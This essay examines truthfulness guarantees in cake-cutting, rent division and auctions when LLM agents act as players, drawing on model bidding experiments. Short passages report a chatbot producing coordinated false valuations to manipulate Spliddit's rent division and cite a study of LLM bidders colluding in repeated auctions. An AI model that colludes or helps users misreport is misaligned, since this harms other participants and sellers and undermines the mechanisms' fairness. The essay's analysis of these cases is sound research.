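Maximin strategy-proofness, which Brams and colleagues proposed, rules out only lies that do better than the truth whatever the other players report. Every proportional mechanism has this property. Suppose a player lies and all the others happen to report her true valuation. The mechanism must give each of them at least 1/n by that valuation, which leaves her at most 1/n. Telling the truth would have given her at least 1/n, so her lie does no better in this case.

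Risk-averse truthfulness means that any lie that could help a player could also hurt her. Its proportional form requires that any such lie could leave her with less than her fair share of 1/n, so it also deters a player who accepts small losses as long as she keeps that share. Freedom from obvious manipulation depends only on the best and worst cases, so players need no beliefs about each other. Troyan and Morrill introduced the idea, and *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) extended it to procedures with several steps.

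In the moving-knife procedure, each of the n players marks the point where the stretch from the left end is worth 1/n of the whole cake to her. The player with the leftmost mark takes that stretch and leaves, and the others mark again from there. *Leftmost leaves* is the same, except that the remaining players mark an equal share of what remains. Even–Paz repeatedly splits the cake into two pieces and the players into two groups. The equitability procedure looks for cuts that give everyone the same fraction of their own total.

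Bu and colleagues add three designs. *Rotating slices* divides each part of the cake into equal slices and gives them to players in an order that changes from one part to the next. With *fixed marks*, each player divides the whole cake in advance into n stretches she values equally. The table treats every procedure as one in which each player reports her whole valuation once.

| Procedure | Maximin strategy-proof | Risk-averse truthful | Proportionally so | Free of obvious manipulation |
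|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-choose | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Moving knife | yes | no | no | yes |
| Even–Paz | yes | depends on ties | no | yes |
| Equitability procedure | yes | unknown | no | yes |
| Leftmost leaves | yes | depends on ties | no | yes |
| Rotating slices | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed marks, whole cake (if players want every part) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed marks, leftovers discarded | yes | yes | yes | no |

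Rotating slices deters a maximin player from lying, but may not deter an expected-value player. Suppose Ann and Ben share a cake, and Ann wants only the left half. The mechanism cuts the cake wherever either player's reported valuation changes, then divides each part into two equal slices. Ann gets the left slice of the first part, the right slice of the second, and so on. If she is honest, she gets exactly half of what she wants. If she claims to value the whole cake evenly, she gets almost everything she wants when Ben's valuation changes only near the right end, but just a quarter of it when his valuation changes only a quarter of the way along.

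How players submit their choices also matters. Ortega and Segal-Halevi show that the moving knife is open to obvious manipulation when a real knife moves until somebody stops it. In a two-player game, a player who stops the knife at her halfway point gets exactly half, while waiting might give her more. In the one-shot version, an honest report could still win her nearly the whole cake.

Some evidence suggests that this property matters to people. Ortega and Segal-Halevi report that participants in the Essex experiment were truthful 44% of the time in procedures without obvious manipulations and 31% of the time in procedures with them. But they were also often truthful in one procedure with an obvious manipulation, which the theory doesn't explain.

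### A lie that can't backfire

The moving knife fails to be risk-averse truthful once there are three players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are dividing a 90-metre strip of land. Ann values every metre equally, Ben wants only the first 30 metres and Cleo wants only the last 60. Ben's mark is at 10 metres, so he takes the first 10 and leaves. If Ann is honest, her next mark is at 40 metres and Cleo's is at 50, so Ann takes the 30 metres between 10 and 40.

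Now suppose Ann claims that each of the first 15 metres is worth 1.5 points to her, each of the next 15 is worth 0.5, and each of the rest is worth 1. Her first mark stays at 30 metres. But after Ben leaves, the stretch worth a third of her claimed total runs from 10 to 45 metres, so she gets 35 metres instead of 30.

Bu and colleagues prove that this lie never leaves Ann worse off. Any stretch worth a third by her false valuation is at least 30 metres long, so she always gets her fair share. The last player can get more than a third, but if Ann would have been last when honest, the lie only moves her marks later, so she is still last and gets the same piece. The same lie is a counterexample to an earlier claim by Brams and colleagues that anyone who misreports in the equitability procedure risks falling below her fair share.

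Both reports guarantee Ann 30 metres, so plain maximin ranks them equally. If she breaks the tie in favour of the report that sometimes brings more, she lies, even though she knows nothing about Ben or Cleo. Fixed marks remove this opportunity, because her marks are at 30 and 60 metres whichever report she makes. She would then get the 50 metres between 10 and 60.

### When agents know something about the others

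Risk-averse truthfulness protects divide-and-choose only while the divider doesn't know the chooser's values. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures how much ignorance a mechanism needs by counting how many other players' reports someone must know before a safe and sometimes profitable lie may exist. The count is zero for the three-player moving knife and one for divide-and-choose, where a divider who knows the chooser's values can safely make a cut that is unequal by the divider's own values.

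An LLM agent can easily learn more than the designer assumed. Its user may mention in the prompt that her brother loves the pasture, the agent may face the same chooser repeatedly, or the chooser's agent may reveal his values in conversation.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models reveal. A sender sees a random number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the sender wants the choice to be higher by a bias b. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only which range the number is in. When b is 0.12, the two ranges are 0 to 0.26 and 0.26 to 1.

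Across eight models and 39,569 messages, senders usually reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82% of the possible information, compared with 18% in equilibrium. These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the format. Telling models to maximise their own payoff made little difference. The four reasoning models could, to varying degrees, name the correct equilibrium ranges when told how many there were, but they didn't use them unprompted.

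This doesn't show that the models sacrificed their payoffs for honesty. The receiver was a statistical program that learned to interpret each model's messages. Against it, the sender lost b², or 0.0144, by revealing the number and would have lost 0.0496 by using the equilibrium ranges, so an expected-value player who understood the receiver would have revealed the number too. In divide-and-choose, a chooser who reveals his values before the cut usually ends up worse off, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues didn't test whether models withhold information when being vague would raise their payoff.

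Players can also pool what they know. Spliddit chooses the envy-free rent division that is best for the worst-off flatmate, a Rawlsian maximin rule. Its developers assumed that users understood the algorithm too poorly to manipulate it. Verma and Unnikrishnan got false valuations from Claude Opus 4.1 with a single plain request. They also tried four coordinated plans on the site's demo, which had five rooms and a total rent of $36.

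With honest reports, each flatmate valued their room at $0.80 more than they paid for it. The last two columns show how the planners did as a group, calculated from those honest valuations.

| Plan | Result | Value minus rent, honest reports | Value minus rent, with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flatmates try to take the best three rooms | They got them | $2.40 | −$0.60 |
| The other two fight back with inflated values | They won two of those rooms, at $9.60 each | $1.60 | −$0.20 |
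| Four flatmates help the fifth | The fifth got the best room for $7 | $3.20 | −$4.00 |
| Two flatmates try to reduce their rent | Their combined rent fell from $17.40 to $14 | $1.60 | −$4.00 |

The plans achieved what the planners asked for, but every group of planners ended up worse off by its own valuations. In the first plan, the two excluded flatmates lost nothing, because lower rent made up for their worse rooms. Verma and Unnikrishnan are right that a chatbot can undermine truthful reporting on such a site, but their examples don't show that its users gain from misreporting. A user who asked for the highest value after rent might get better advice.

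### When agents accept some risk

Risk-averse truthfulness also assumes that players refuse any lie that could hurt them, however unlikely the harm, but few players are that cautious. Suppose a lie gains 10 points with probability 0.99 and loses 10 otherwise. A player refuses it only if her ρ is above 0.46. That is about six times the ρ of someone who would accept 9 points in place of a coin flip between 100 and nothing.

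Most models in the token lotteries were much less cautious, and those that looked extremely cautious in the collective game may have been following a habit. A designer therefore shouldn't count on a small chance of loss to keep agents honest.

### When agents misjudge the worst case

A player who refuses every risk still has to know which move is safe. Auctions are a good test of this because the best bid is known exactly from theory. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the item is worth $30 to a bidder, she can't lose money by bidding $30, because she never pays more than her own bid. Bidding $25 protects her no further, and if the best rival bid is $27, she misses a $3 profit. The worst case for any bid up to $30 is zero profit, so plain maximin ranks these bids equally, and caution gives her no reason to bid less than $30.

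Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models because these models still make mistakes. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49. In some runs they submitted sealed bids. In others, the price rose in steps, each bidder decided whether to stay or leave, and the last one remaining paid the price at which the previous bidder left. Both versions have the same rule for who wins and what they pay.

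| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models bid too little in this auction, where people usually bid too much. Their most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay what they bid.

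Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed format and changed the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Spells out what happens after winning and after losing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Asks for the worst case of each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
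| Gives the bidder a risk-averse persona | $3.20 | $4.71 |

When asked for worst cases, the models discussed them in 43% of their written plans, up from 2%, but their bids barely improved. The cautious persona made bids worse. Telling a model to play safe therefore doesn't necessarily make it the careful player that designers assume. The evidence is limited, though, because none of the four larger changes in the table is statistically significant when each model counts as one observation.

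Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that GPT-5 mini bid close to optimally in sealed-bid auctions. Its average error in second-price auctions was 0.2% of the average optimal bid, compared with 8.7% for the older GPT-4o. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, its error was 0.1%. With three bidders, GPT-5 mini bid two thirds of its value, which is the equilibrium bid if everyone maximises expected value. The equilibrium bid would be 80% of value if everyone maximised the expected square root of profit.

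That result shows only that the model can play for expected value on request. The prompt told every bidder to maximise expected profit, and the formula is in textbooks. When the price rose step by step, a format that helped weaker models, GPT-5 mini stated the best strategy but never completed the procedure, so it produced no usable bids.

An auction can also give the item to the right bidder when the bids aren't truthful. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a similar sealed auction 30 times with each of two Llama models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled the bidder's value for the item every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once and ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. The right bidder won all 60 auctions, so a designer who checked only who won would have thought the two models equally truthful.

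### A divider who cuts at 0.7

Suppose the divider values a cake evenly from 0 to 1. Her prompt says that if she cuts at 0.7, there is an 80% chance that the chooser will take the smaller, right-hand piece. An expected-value player makes that cut, as the earlier calculation showed. The table shows what happens with two possible choosers, one who puts 60% of his value in the last 0.3 of the cake and one who values the cake evenly.

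| Cut | Chooser | Divider gets | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prefers the right end | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | Values the cake evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Prefers the right end | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Values the cake evenly | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The chooser gets at least half by his own values, whether the divider is cautious, reckless or bad at arithmetic. The two pieces make up the whole cake, so wherever she cuts, at least one piece is worth half or more to him, and he can take it.

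The divider no longer cuts truthfully, and the prediction that she gets exactly half no longer holds. If the chooser values the cake evenly, the divider ends up preferring his piece to her own, so the division isn't envy-free either. She chose to take that risk, but if she is an agent, the person she acts for may not have agreed to it.

Anyone who reads her cut as her halfway point will also wrongly conclude that she values the last 0.3 of the cake as much as the rest. A platform that reused this estimate in a later division would start from a false valuation.

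### An agent that gives too much away

Classical division procedures guarantee a fair share to anyone who follows the method. Ianovski quotes Hugo Steinhaus, who wrote in 1948 that "the greed, the ignorance, and the envy of other partners" can't deprive a player of it. But a player can still give it away. The rules allow the sister's agent to cut an evenly valued plot at 0.3 to give her brother more. He can then take the larger piece and leave her with 0.3, a loss that falls entirely on her.

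A truthful mechanism wouldn't prevent this either. Truthfulness means players can't gain by misreporting, but an agent that doesn't maximise its own payoff may misreport even at a loss to itself. The loss can also fall on someone else. Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If the second bids only 55, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the seller receives 55 instead of 65.

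Even when the divider gambles, the chooser can guarantee himself at least half the cake by his own valuation, but an over-generous chooser gives this up. If he values the cake evenly and takes the smaller piece after a cut at 0.7, he gets 0.3 and the divider gets 0.7. A divider who learns of this habit has an incentive to keep cutting off-centre. The pirate study suggests that LLM choosers would rarely take the smaller piece, but nobody has tested them in this role.

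### What a designer can do

Some guarantees hold for every type of player, and a designer should prefer them where they exist. In an auction with a rising price, for example, whenever a bidder could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Economists call this property *obvious strategy-proofness*. Maximin and expected-value players can both follow the strategy safely, whatever they believe about the other bidders. Obvious strategy-proofness implies ordinary truthfulness, so by the impossibility theorem no deterministic cake-cutting mechanism can combine it with proportionality.

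If some randomness is acceptable, a procedure that Bu and colleagues adapt from Mossel and Tamuz comes close. It cuts the cake wherever anyone's reported valuation changes, divides each part into n equal slices and hands them out at random. Suppose the sister values the vineyard at 80 points and the pasture at 20, while her brother values the whole plot evenly. If she is honest, she gets half the vineyard and half the pasture, worth exactly 50 points. If she claims to value the plot evenly too, she gets either the vineyard or the pasture on a coin flip, which still averages 50 points but could leave her with 20. A maximin player therefore prefers honesty, an expected-value player gains nothing by lying, and only a player who likes risk has a reason to lie.

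The drawback of this robustness is that an honest player always gets exactly her fair share, so nobody benefits from the siblings' different tastes, and the land ends up in scattered strips. Divide-and-choose with an informed divider could give the sister nearly 80 points while her brother still got half.

An easier step is to explain why honesty is safe. Zhu and colleagues also had models rank schools in a procedure where a rejection never harms a student's chances at the next school on her list. Adding a short explanation of this rule reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompting models to plan through the rounds made their rankings worse overall.

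Where a promise depends on the player's type, the designer should test the exact model and prompt in the exact mechanism. She can assign the valuations herself and compare every report with them, as well as checking who gets what. Her tests should include cases where a lie is safe, where a lie is risky but beneficial on average, and where the agent would lose by being generous. She should also count the runs that an agent fails to finish.

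The designer needs to repeat these tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. In the repeated first-price auctions in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), bidders earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value with one prompt introduction and 0.6% with another. On an open platform, where users bring their own agents, the designer can't test every combination, so she should build on guarantees like the chooser's half, which a player can secure against any type of agent.
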